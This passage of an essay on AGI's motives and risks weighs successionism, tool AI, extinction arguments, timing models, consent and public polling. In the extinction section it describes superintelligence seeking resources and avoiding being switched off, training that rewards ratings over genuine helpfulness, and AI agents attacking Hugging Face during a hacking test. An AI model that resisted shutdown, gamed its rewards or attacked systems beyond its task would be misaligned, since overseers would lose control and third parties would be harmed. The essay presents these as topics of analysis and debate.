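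One objection is that made-up goals feel hollow. A mathematician who hoped to be the first to prove a theorem can still work on it as a puzzle, but she will know that a machine could have proved it quickly. For people like her, play replaces only part of what they have lost. But most people have never expected to advance human knowledge. They find purpose largely in supporting and caring for people they know. Machines threaten the caring less, because people may want care from someone in particular.

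These replies would be weaker if AI companions became good enough that people stopped wanting one another's company. They also assume that people have enough money and freedom to choose their own projects. People can have close friends and absorbing hobbies in a country whose rulers ignore them, so even a good reply about purpose does not answer the argument about influence.

### Successionism

Bostrom and Danaher assume that people will still be around to play. Others expect machines to replace humanity altogether, and some welcome this. Successionism is the view that such a replacement would be good, or at least acceptable. Someone can hold this view without predicting that the replacement will happen, and vice versa.

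Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* later impressed Turing, wrote in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863 that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to us. He signed the letter "Cellarius" and ended it by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. He was at least half joking, but the letter shows that someone can expect machines to take over without approving of it.

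Hans Moravec approved of machines taking people's place. He argued that people pass on more to their children through culture than through genes, and that machines could inherit the culture without the slow and fragile body. In a later book, *Robot* (1999), he wrote that we should give these descendants every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Parents usually hope that their children will outdo them, and he saw no reason to feel differently about machines.

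Richard Sutton has more influence inside the field, because he helped found reinforcement learning, the method of training a system through rewards. He set out his case in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
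4. Over time, the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to people who have enhanced themselves with it. The steps in his argument support that prediction, although the fourth is doubtful, since the cleverest people rarely run countries. They do not show that succession would be good, because something can be inevitable and still worth delaying, as death is. To argue that it would be good, he turns to the history of the universe, which he sees as having moved from dust to stars to life, and now to things that living beings design. He thinks we should be proud of starting this last stage, and that it is up to us whether to regard the machines as our offspring.

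Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, uses "worthy successor" to mean an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would prefer it, rather than humanity, to decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value, so a machine wouldn't qualify just by defeating us.

| Who | Will machines take over? | Would it be good? |
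|---|---|---|
| Butler, in the 1863 letter | Yes, unless people destroy them | No |
| Moravec | Yes | Yes, as when children succeed their parents |
| Sutton | Yes, or enhanced people will | Yes, on the whole |
| Faggella | Probably, in the long run | Only if the successor is worthy |
| Kulveit and colleagues | They could, if current trends continue | No |

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, seems to have held such views. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page had argued at a party that digital life was the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. When Elon Musk asked how he could be sure that machines wouldn't destroy what people care about, Page accused him of being "speciesist", of treating some life as inferior because it was made of silicon. This is a secondhand account of a late-night argument, and it doesn't show that Google bought DeepMind because of Page's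 views.

### Objections to handing over the future

The simplest objection is that about 8 billion people are alive now, and most have never agreed to give up their place. Successionists can reply that nobody asks the old for permission before having children. The change could also take centuries, with fewer births in each generation and nobody dying early. In that case it would harm no one in the ordinary sense.

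The philosopher Samuel Scheffler describes a case that makes this reply less comforting. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines that everyone becomes infertile, so the people now alive live out their natural lives but no one comes after them. Scheffler thinks many would lose interest in what they were doing, from cancer research to writing novels, because they had counted on future people to carry it on. A successionist could answer that machines would carry it on. But machines don't need a cure for cancer, and whether this answer is any comfort depends on what they care about.

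Page's charge of speciesism raises a question about fairness. If pain matters equally in a person and a pig, it seems arbitrary to say a mind counts for less because it runs on chips. Most successionists accept something like this, and so do many people who oppose them. But people can give machines' interests their proper weight without giving machines everything. In "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who concluded that they should manage our affairs. He thought people could reasonably resist, and that it would be strange to ask them to judge the question as if they weren't human.

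Successionism also depends on machines having experiences worth having. If they don't, a galaxy full of them would contain no joy and nobody to appreciate anything in it. Bostrom called such a future a "Disneyland without children". 80,000 Hours lists replacement by AI systems with no conscious experience among the outcomes that could remove most of the future's value. Faggella makes consciousness a condition for this reason, but no one knows how to test for it, partly because a machine trained on human writing will talk about its feelings whether or not it has any.

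Successionists sometimes answer that the possible gain is large enough to outweigh the doubt about whether machines can have worthwhile experiences. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that they can, and that if so, they could fill the future with 100 times as much worthwhile experience as people could. The expected value is then 0.10 × 100 = 10 times what people would achieve. This calculation works only if experiences can be added up and it doesn't matter who has them, which many philosophers reject.

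Even someone who accepts the sum has a good reason to wait. Handing over the future is probably irreversible, and waiting would give people time to understand consciousness better before they decide. By the successionists' own measure, waiting would lose very little. As the universe expands, the part of it that we could ever reach shrinks by roughly one part in five billion each year. A delay of a thousand years would therefore lose about one part in five million, so even a small chance of avoiding a mistake would justify it. 80,000 Hours accepts that humanity might one day be happy to give way to AI systems it considers worthy descendants, and worries mainly that people will do so without meaning to. Faggella also opposes the current race, and wants governments to coordinate before anyone builds a successor by accident.

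## Whether the benefits require AGI, and whether they justify the risk

A successionist can wait a thousand years for AGI, but someone newly diagnosed with motor neurone disease can usually expect to live only two to four more years. Such a patient may have a strong reason to want AGI soon, provided that a cure requires it and the danger to everyone else isn't too great.

### Tools in place of AGI

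Aguirre thinks people would lose little if governments banned systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Developers could still build narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which by his figures took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4. They could also build general "oracles" that answer questions but don't act on the answers, or train a model that is nearly as good as humans at everything and far better in one field. For bigger jobs, they could combine several limited systems in ways people can understand, with no single part close to AGI.

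He acknowledges that tools can be dangerous too, comparing them to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. If a tool acts partly on its own, he wants its developers to state how likely it is to exceed its limits and to justify that estimate, as engineers do in other dangerous industries.

Aguirre argues that human scientists can make progress in physics and medicine without AGI, and says that biologists and chemists would make good use of better tools. He admits that curing every disease would take longer this way, and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that people could still build AGI later, when they know how to do it safely, and that almost everyone would then benefit, whereas by rushing they could lose everything. Those who benefit would not include patients who die during the wait. About 62 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay would come too late for some 600 million.

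In *AGI*, Rowson (2026), a chess grandmaster and philosopher, objects to the goal of building AGI. He doubts that most of the world's major problems come from a lack of intelligence: "the problem with Satan is not that he has a low IQ". He blames greed, warmongering, status-seeking and perverse incentives, which a cleverer machine might make worse. He makes an exception for medicine, where open-ended reasoning might help with incurable diseases.

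Rowson is probably right about wars, but inventions can change incentives without making anyone less greedy. Solar panels became about 90 percent cheaper during the 2010s, and many power companies that had shown little interest in the climate began buying them to save money.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, also think AGI is the wrong goal, but they focus on how researchers choose what to work on. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is "generality debt", in which developers count on a system's flexibility and put off deciding what it is for. Another is the "goal lottery", in which a goal is adopted because of luck or money instead of merit. For example, researchers neglected neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, for decades while companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs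 that followed rules written by specialists.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals in many ways. They argue that keeping AGI as a goal but defining it better, for instance with graded levels like those for self-driving cars, would not be enough, because people often adopt AGI as a goal out of a desire for one grand vision for the whole field, which leaves little room for other goals. Their example of neural networks, which were once neglected, is a good argument for funding unfashionable ideas. But it also favours generality, because neural networks could learn almost any subject from data, while each expert system covered only one.

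### Why tools may not stay tools

The commercial reply to Aguirre is that one general system costs less than thousands of narrow ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general model costs $2 billion to train and can do 10,000 jobs. If a separate tool for each job costs $2 million, because each needs its own data and engineers, the whole set costs $20 billion. Narrow jobs can also require broad knowledge. For example, a driverless car is safer if it can work out that a child may follow a ball into the road.

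Aguirre partly concedes both points, acknowledging that systems made of separate parts may take more engineering than one huge network and that driving requires a lot of knowledge about the world. He proposes a legal limit on computing power, which would rule out the huge network and make the safer design the practical choice. Tool AI would then depend on enforcing that limit, because it would not win out in the market otherwise.

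The other reply is that tools tend to turn into agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves you to drive. The writer Gwern Branwen answered in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step and can learn more by choosing their own experiments. In March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 went on sale, a programmer released Auto-GPT, which fed GPT-4's answers back to it as new instructions so that it could pursue a goal by itself.

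Aguirre accepts that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or to avoid questions about what to do. A ban on autonomy would also have to cover what customers add to a tool after they buy it. These replies show that AGI may be cheaper than a collection of tools and hard to prevent, but not that curing a disease requires it.

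### Alzheimer's disease with and without AGI

Alzheimer's disease is a good test of whether the benefits require AGI, because biologists still disagree about its causes. A narrow system can design a molecule to block a particular protein, but it can't determine whether that protein is the right target. A system that had learned genetics, immunology and brain imaging might identify a better one, so generality would probably help.

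Autonomy would mainly add speed. An oracle could rank twenty explanations of the disease and leave scientists to choose among them and run the experiments. In the earlier example of a drug that takes ten years, tools that double the speed of thinking cut the total to eight years, and an autonomous system that thinks ten times as fast as people cuts it to 6.4. AGI would therefore save another 1.6 years, which could prevent nearly 3 million deaths, since dementia kills about 1.8 million people a year.

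If AGI gave the same head start on every cause of death, it could save at most about 100 million people, or 1.2 percent of everyone alive. If every life counts equally, that head start wouldn't justify more than a 1.2 percent risk of killing everybody. A ten-year head start would raise the limit to about 7.5 percent. People who want AGI for medicine could reply that it would also find cures that scientists with tools would never find. If so, the limit would be much higher. But people who argue for speed often compare AGI with medicine as it is now, when the relevant comparison is with good tools.

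### The extinction argument

Many researchers think the risk is far higher than 1.2 percent. MIRI reaches its conclusion that superintelligence would probably kill everyone in four steps:

1. AI won't stop improving when it reaches human level.
2. A superintelligence would very likely pursue goals.
3. They would very likely be the wrong goals.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

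In support of the first step, MIRI notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than brain cells can fire. Engineers can often give an AI system more computing power by connecting more chips, while the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human after three days of practice.

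The second step is plausible because customers want systems that finish long projects, which requires working towards a result despite obstacles. The third rests on the way companies train AI, which is by rewarding behaviour they can observe. A system whose goal is to help people may behave identically in training to one whose only goal is high ratings. The fourth step is plausible because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a superintelligence could kill people for these reasons without hating them.

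Because the argument needs every step, small differences in confidence at each step can produce large differences in the final estimate. Someone who gives each step a 95 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets an 81 percent chance of extinction. At 70 percent per step, the result is 24 percent. Geoffrey Hinton has said that he would tell governments there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, but that he actually thinks the risk is above 50 percent.

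Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), give the best-known sceptical answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity, but say that its benefits and harms come when people deploy it, which gives companies and governments many chances to intervene. Most limits on an AI system's power, such as laws and slow institutions, lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think people can control AI without giving it the right goals, much as a bank can require two signatures on large payments without knowing whether its clerks are honest.

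Developers' experiments are a problem for this view, because they can cause harm before anyone deploys the system. In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test run by OpenAI. Rowson takes the attack as evidence that AI systems seek whatever helps them reach a goal, as the fourth step implies. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blames OpenAI for removing restrictions from a common kind of software and containing it poorly. Both could be right, since a tendency to get around obstacles is most dangerous when containment is weak.

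Newport, a computer scientist, also says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. He published this in September 2026, two months before a language model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The proof makes it harder to be confident that superintelligence is many breakthroughs away, though it doesn't refute him. Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected few real-world mental tasks at which AI far outperforms people, and mathematics now looks like one such task.

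They say rapid progress shouldn't change anyone's mind about their view, because they predict slow effects even from very capable AI. So far, AI accounts for a tiny share of large companies' spending, which supports this prediction. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) replies that the effects may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies.

### AGI in three years or in fifteen

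People who take the danger seriously may still disagree about how long to wait. Mironov (2026), in *Motivations and incentives around AGI*, gives an example with invented numbers. In it, AGI could arrive in 3 years with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, or in 15 years with a 5 percent chance. Either way, if people survive, AGI has a 20 percent chance of curing all illness, including ageing. Mironov asks which option you would prefer if you cared only about your own life.

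In recent American life tables, about 99.6 percent of 30-year-olds live another 3 years and 97.5 percent live another 15. Roughly 90 percent of 75-year-olds live another 3 years and 35 percent live another 15. A 75-year-old's chance of a cure under the fast option is therefore 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.20, or 14.4 percent.

| | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old: killed by AGI | 20% | 5% |
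| 30-year-old: lives to be cured | 15.9% | 18.5% |
| 75-year-old: killed by AGI | 18% | 2% |
| 75-year-old: lives to be cured | 14.4% | 6.7% |

Waiting gives the 30-year-old both a better chance of a cure and a lower risk of being killed by AGI. For the 75-year-old, waiting more than halves the chance of a cure but removes most of the danger of being killed by AGI. An 18 percent chance of losing the ten or so years that a 78-year-old can expect is an average loss of nearly two years. The fast option is therefore better for a 75-year-old only if a cure would add more than about 20 years of life. If 12 more years of research raised the chance of a cure from 20 to above 43 percent, the slow option would give the 75-year-old a better chance of a cure than the fast one.

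Waiting improves your chance of getting a cure if your chance of surviving the extra 12 years is above 84 percent (0.80/0.95). For Americans, the chance of surviving that long drops below 84 percent in their late fifties, and most people in the world are younger than that.

The same rule applies to humanity if future generations count. Old people die during the wait, but humanity continues unless something else wipes it out. The fast option would be better only if other dangers had at least a 16 percent chance of wiping out humanity within those 12 years, or about 1.4 percent a year. At that rate, humanity would have a one in four chance of surviving the next century. Few people think the risk from other dangers is anywhere near that high.

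*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk from AGI with the risk from everything else. In the model, the best time to deploy AGI is when another year of safety work would remove no more risk than the year adds. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people who value their own survival would accept a higher risk.

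Counting future people makes the case for waiting stronger. Nick Bostrom once estimated that 10¹⁶ future people could live on Earth. If so, a year's delay that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million would save 100 million lives on average, more than the number lost in a year. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, objected in a 2025 position paper to letting far-future effects dominate present needs, such as building a hospital. In Mironov's example, though, the case for waiting hardly depends on future people. Waiting avoids 1.2 billion deaths on average among people alive today, while the earlier chance of a cure would save at most about 120 million.

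### Bostrom's case for speed

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) leaves out future generations, which surprised many readers because Bostrom is known partly for arguing that they should count. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had titled a book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, from old age or some earlier cause.

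His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they might live about 1,400 years at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%

Bostrom says this result applies only to life expectancy under these assumptions, and changing the assumptions changes it a lot. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. If people valued each future year 3 percent less than the one before, which is Bostrom's own middle setting, his formula would give a limit of 44 percent even with a 1,400-year lifespan. An average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. A drug that killed 97 patients out of 100 and gave the other three 1,400 years each would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42,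 but no regulator would approve it.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. In his model, waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as a year of research lowers the risk from AI by more than your ordinary chance of dying that year. Suppose AGI is ready now with a 20 percent risk, and research cuts the remaining risk by about 11 percent a year, which would bring it to 5 percent in 12 years, as in Mironov's example. The best delay under Bostrom's formula is then only about 15 months.

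That short delay depends on assuming that everyone has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, whatever their age. Bostrom chose that rate to give a life expectancy of 40 years, but most people's risk is much lower until they are old. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. At that rate, the same formula gives a delay of about 11 years. The best delay for people alive today would be somewhat shorter, because they get older while they wait, but still much longer than 15 months.

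Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to advance fastest when researchers can test the real system. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into secret or military projects, or becoming permanent. His own plan has a similar weakness, because whoever has AGI would have to leave an extremely valuable system mostly unused while rivals, as he acknowledges, are only months behind.

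He accepts that better medicine would affect when to build AGI. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years without AGI, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years. Successful medical tools would therefore make AGI less urgent as well as less necessary.

### Who may accept the risk for everyone

Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want AGI sooner than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He argues that society should move faster if it gives extra weight to the worst off. But if the poorest people are dying of diseases that doctors can already treat, better clinics would help them sooner than AGI would, and without its risks.

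The surgery comparison fails on consent. A patient agrees to risk one life, usually their own, but a company that builds superintelligence would risk the lives of all 8 billion people, most of whom are healthy, without asking them. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save you and your family five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and you could do so because the driver asked.

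Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for AI's benefits their "Faust parameter." His own is 2 percent, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström points out that the risks would accumulate if developers accepted a 2 percent risk for each new model. After 35 such releases, humanity's chance of survival would be about 49 percent (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49).

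The people who make the decision may also gain the most from it. Mironov imagines a button that has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise brings prosperity. A chief executive who presses it faces the same chance of death as ordinary people but might also gain enormous and lasting power. The executive could therefore sincerely consider the gamble worthwhile even if it is a bad one for nearly everyone else. The same is true of rulers, and a race gives each of them another reason to press first.

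*Full speed ahead!*, Häggström's 2026 reply to Bostrom, criticises him for not mentioning consent. Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He accepts that giving all 8 billion people a veto, like the one each patient has in medicine, would block almost any large project. He also criticises Bostrom for assuming that people mainly want more years of pleasant life, when many also care about their grandchildren or about humanity continuing.

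A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would cite the paper's calculation to support faster AI development, even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't defend its narrow viewpoint as the correct one, and that he was working out what one part of a more complicated ethical view would imply.

Someone dying of cancer could object that they never agreed to a delay either, and they would suffer for it if Häggström's majority voted to wait. But most people think it is worse to put someone in danger than to fail to rescue them, and regulators already keep untested drugs off the market even though some patients die waiting. Doctors can sometimes let a dying volunteer try such a drug because it endangers nobody else, but a volunteer can't try AGI without endangering other people. A vote would also leave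 out children, who are almost a third of the world's population and have the most years to lose.

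## How the motives are weighed in public debate

Häggström wants a worldwide vote before anyone builds superintelligence. No such vote has been held, and opinion polls are the nearest substitute. Most recent polls are American, and they show more about people's hopes and fears than about how much danger people would accept in return for the benefits.

### What people hope for and fear

One of the largest polls is the Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans that Teslo cited. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese news report from June, Anthropic included people who had never used a chatbot and weighted the answers to match the census. It asked respondents to pick their three greatest hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's came first, with 48 percent, followed by helping disabled people, with 36 percent. Technological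 progress and an easier life tied for third, with 23 percent each. Random picks would have given each hope about 18 percent (3/17), so the two in third place did only slightly better than chance. Therapy and relief from loneliness came last.

This ranking favors builders who talk about medicine over those who sell companions. But it doesn't show how strongly people feel, because someone who expects little good from AI may still choose cures when given a list of hopes.

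People who want AI to find cures may not want it to diagnose or treat them. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, 60 percent were uncomfortable with AI doing medical tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30 percent were comfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). Respondents were generally open to AI helping with medical and administrative work if a human reviewed it. The AI they were open to is closer to Aguirre's Tool AI than to an autonomous system.

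The most common fear in Anthropic's survey was job loss. After that, 56 percent worried that people would become unable to think without AI, and 52 percent worried about misleading information. Respondents worried much more about criminals and governments misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

In the British survey that Cave, Coughlan and Dihal published in 2019, respondents most welcomed the ideas of an easier life and a longer one, and obsolescence was among the ideas that worried them most. So work and health were already prominent before chatbots became popular, although the two surveys asked different questions in different countries. A quarter of the British respondents thought AI meant robots, so some were probably judging a different technology from the one companies later sold.

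Pew regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The share who are more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to over half, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026).

Many people are both hopeful and worried about AI. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer questioned Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. One lawyer in Israel used AI to review contracts and feared losing the ability to read them without it. Claude users are probably more hopeful than the general public, but the interviews still give good reason not to sort people into supporters and opponents.

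### How wording changes the answers

Small changes in wording can greatly change a poll's results. In 1941 the pollster Donald Rugg reported that 54 percent of Americans would "forbid" public speeches against democracy, while 75 percent would "not allow" them. The two answers mean the same thing, but "forbid" sounds harsher.

Answers to questions about human survival are especially hard to interpret. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans said that AI could destroy humanity. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73 percent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand can truthfully say that AI "could" destroy humanity and that this is concerning. The Quinnipiac poll also found that Americans worried much more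 about people using AI to harm others, which fits Anthropic's results. Neither poll's main result shows what chance of extinction people would accept in exchange for a cure for cancer.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supported it. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. None of the heads of the leading AI companies signed.

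The institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proved safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. The 64 percent includes both people who would welcome a safe superintelligence and people who want none at all. Hardly anyone, including the builders, opposes safety, so the result doesn't show how much proof people would demand or how long they would wait for it.

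Opposition to an AI race crosses party lines. For example, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reported that conservative, progressive and civil society groups had agreed on shared principles for AI in March 2026.

Poll support for AI safety rules means more when the question mentions the rules' drawbacks. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. Respondents might answer differently if they were told that slower development would delay cures or let China catch up.

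A choice between two statements can also make opinion look more settled than it is. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey that Elon University ran in May 2026. Sixty-four percent agreed that AI would undermine our sense of purpose by "replacing human beings in most tasks", while the other 36 percent chose the statement that AI would help us find greater purpose by "freeing human beings from most routine tasks". "Replacing" sounds worse than "freeing", and only the hopeful statement limits AI to routine work. The survey also asked how confident people were that others would keep their motivation and purpose as AI advances. Forty-six percent were not confident and 15 percent were. The remaining 39 percent gave neither answer, but they still had to choose a side in the first question.

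It is also unclear whom the Elon survey represents. Rainie and Anderson call the respondents "U.S. adults" in the findings and "U.S. adult LLM users" in the notes. If they questioned only people who use language models, they missed those who dislike AI too much to try it.

### Builders and the public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results. The sample sizes and the last two rows of the table come from a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

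| | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
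| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The researchers calculated the growth rates by putting each survey respondent's answers into an economic model, so the rates depend on the model as well as the answers. Even the public's figure is about twice the usual American growth rate.

Anthropic's staff may expect more because they use stronger models and use them more often. They may also have joined the company because they already expected AI to change the world, and many of them own shares that will be worth more if it does. A similar gap exists outside Anthropic. In a 2024 Pew survey, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public.

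In both of Anthropic's groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Builders seem to expect the same kind of disruption as everyone else, but more of it. This counts against the idea that they keep building AI because they have a more optimistic view of how the job market works.

### What people disagree about

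Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many prominent builders and critics of AI. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and break the argument for each into premises. A premise could be a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. They then used the models to compare the premises of optimists and pessimists, including people who had never met, and find those that couldn't both be true.

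The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do now and consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from its failures. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also thinks new technology has always led people to develop countermeasures. Yampolskiy thinks keeping control of a superintelligence would be like writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a mistake.

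More trials like those described earlier would not settle the disagreement about AI companions, because it is about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, cites measurements showing that it reduces loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman accepts the measurements but doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is what people should seek.

Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate some jobs. They disagree about whether a few people will collect the gains and whether displaced workers will find new jobs without government help. Evidence could resolve both of these questions. They also disagree about whether the government should act even if the change benefits people on average, which is partly a question of fairness.

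Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern across the podcast. Guests who disagreed about extinction or jobs mostly differed in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes, while definitions and values mattered much more in disagreements about relationships. Some opposing views were compatible. For example, an optimist who says AI will make the country richer and a pessimist who says it will ruin translators could both be right. Optimistic and pessimistic conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs about extinction, 37 percent of those about jobs and 26 percent of those about relationships.

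The study probably understates the importance of values. Speakers left 43 percent of their value premises unstated, and the language models had to infer them. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a podcast host has little reason to ask the harder question of how much risk is acceptable. Bostrom and Häggström could agree on every forecast and still disagree about consent and future generations. Podcast guests are also not typical of the public, who may have no detailed forecast.

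Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied the frames, or ready-made interpretations, that people use when they can't follow every development in AI. They used a computer to find recurring topics in millions of newspaper articles and tweets from 2018 to 2024, and discussed these topics in 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They identified three debates: whether engineers design AI's abilities from the top down or the abilities emerge as systems grow, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow down or speed up its development.

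How people think of AI can affect what they expect it to do. A warning that AI may seize power sounds confused to someone who thinks of it as a tool and worries about who owns it, but makes immediate sense to someone who thinks of it as a mind. The study was designed to develop a theory, so it doesn't show how often these frames change people's opinions. But Anthis and colleagues warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote because people fall back on a familiar frame, and something like this happened to a letter about the pace of AI in the summer of 2026.

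### The dispute over pace in 2026

On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later 1,171. The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The letter argues that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. It adds that society may then need more time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and the world has no way to slow everyone at once. The signers therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

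The letter asks for a way to slow AI development but doesn't say when to use it. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported it as a request to slow down now. Some signers did want that. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help people recognise that they might need to coordinate, and he wanted the companies to start designing ways to do so without waiting for the government. In terms of the race game described earlier, the signers were saying they would hold back if they could trust their rivals to do the same.

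Amodei went further in an essay that September and called for a slowdown, which Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed. In November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require frontier labs to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training. A lab with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause, so the proposal falls far short of the ban in the 2025 statement.

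David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The term describes a regulator that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. Safety rules can help large companies because the cost of following them doesn't grow in step with sales. If the required tests cost $50 million a year, an invented figure, they would take less than a tenth of a percent of Anthropic's sales but half the sales of a start-up that takes in $100 million. AT&T is a well-known precedent. Theodore Vail, who ran the company, welcomed government regulation in the early twentieth century, and it kept its near-monopoly of American telephones until the 1980s.

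Whether the charge fits Amodei's plan depends on which companies the plan covers. If only frontier labs have to pay for the tests, the start-up pays nothing and may gain on those labs. The waiting period wouldn't obviously favour anyone in the United States, because a lab three months behind would also have to wait once its model became strong enough, and would still be three months behind. Chinese labs not covered by the law could catch up by up to 90 days each time. Sacks has an interest here as a technology investor, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

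### Why builders warn about their own product

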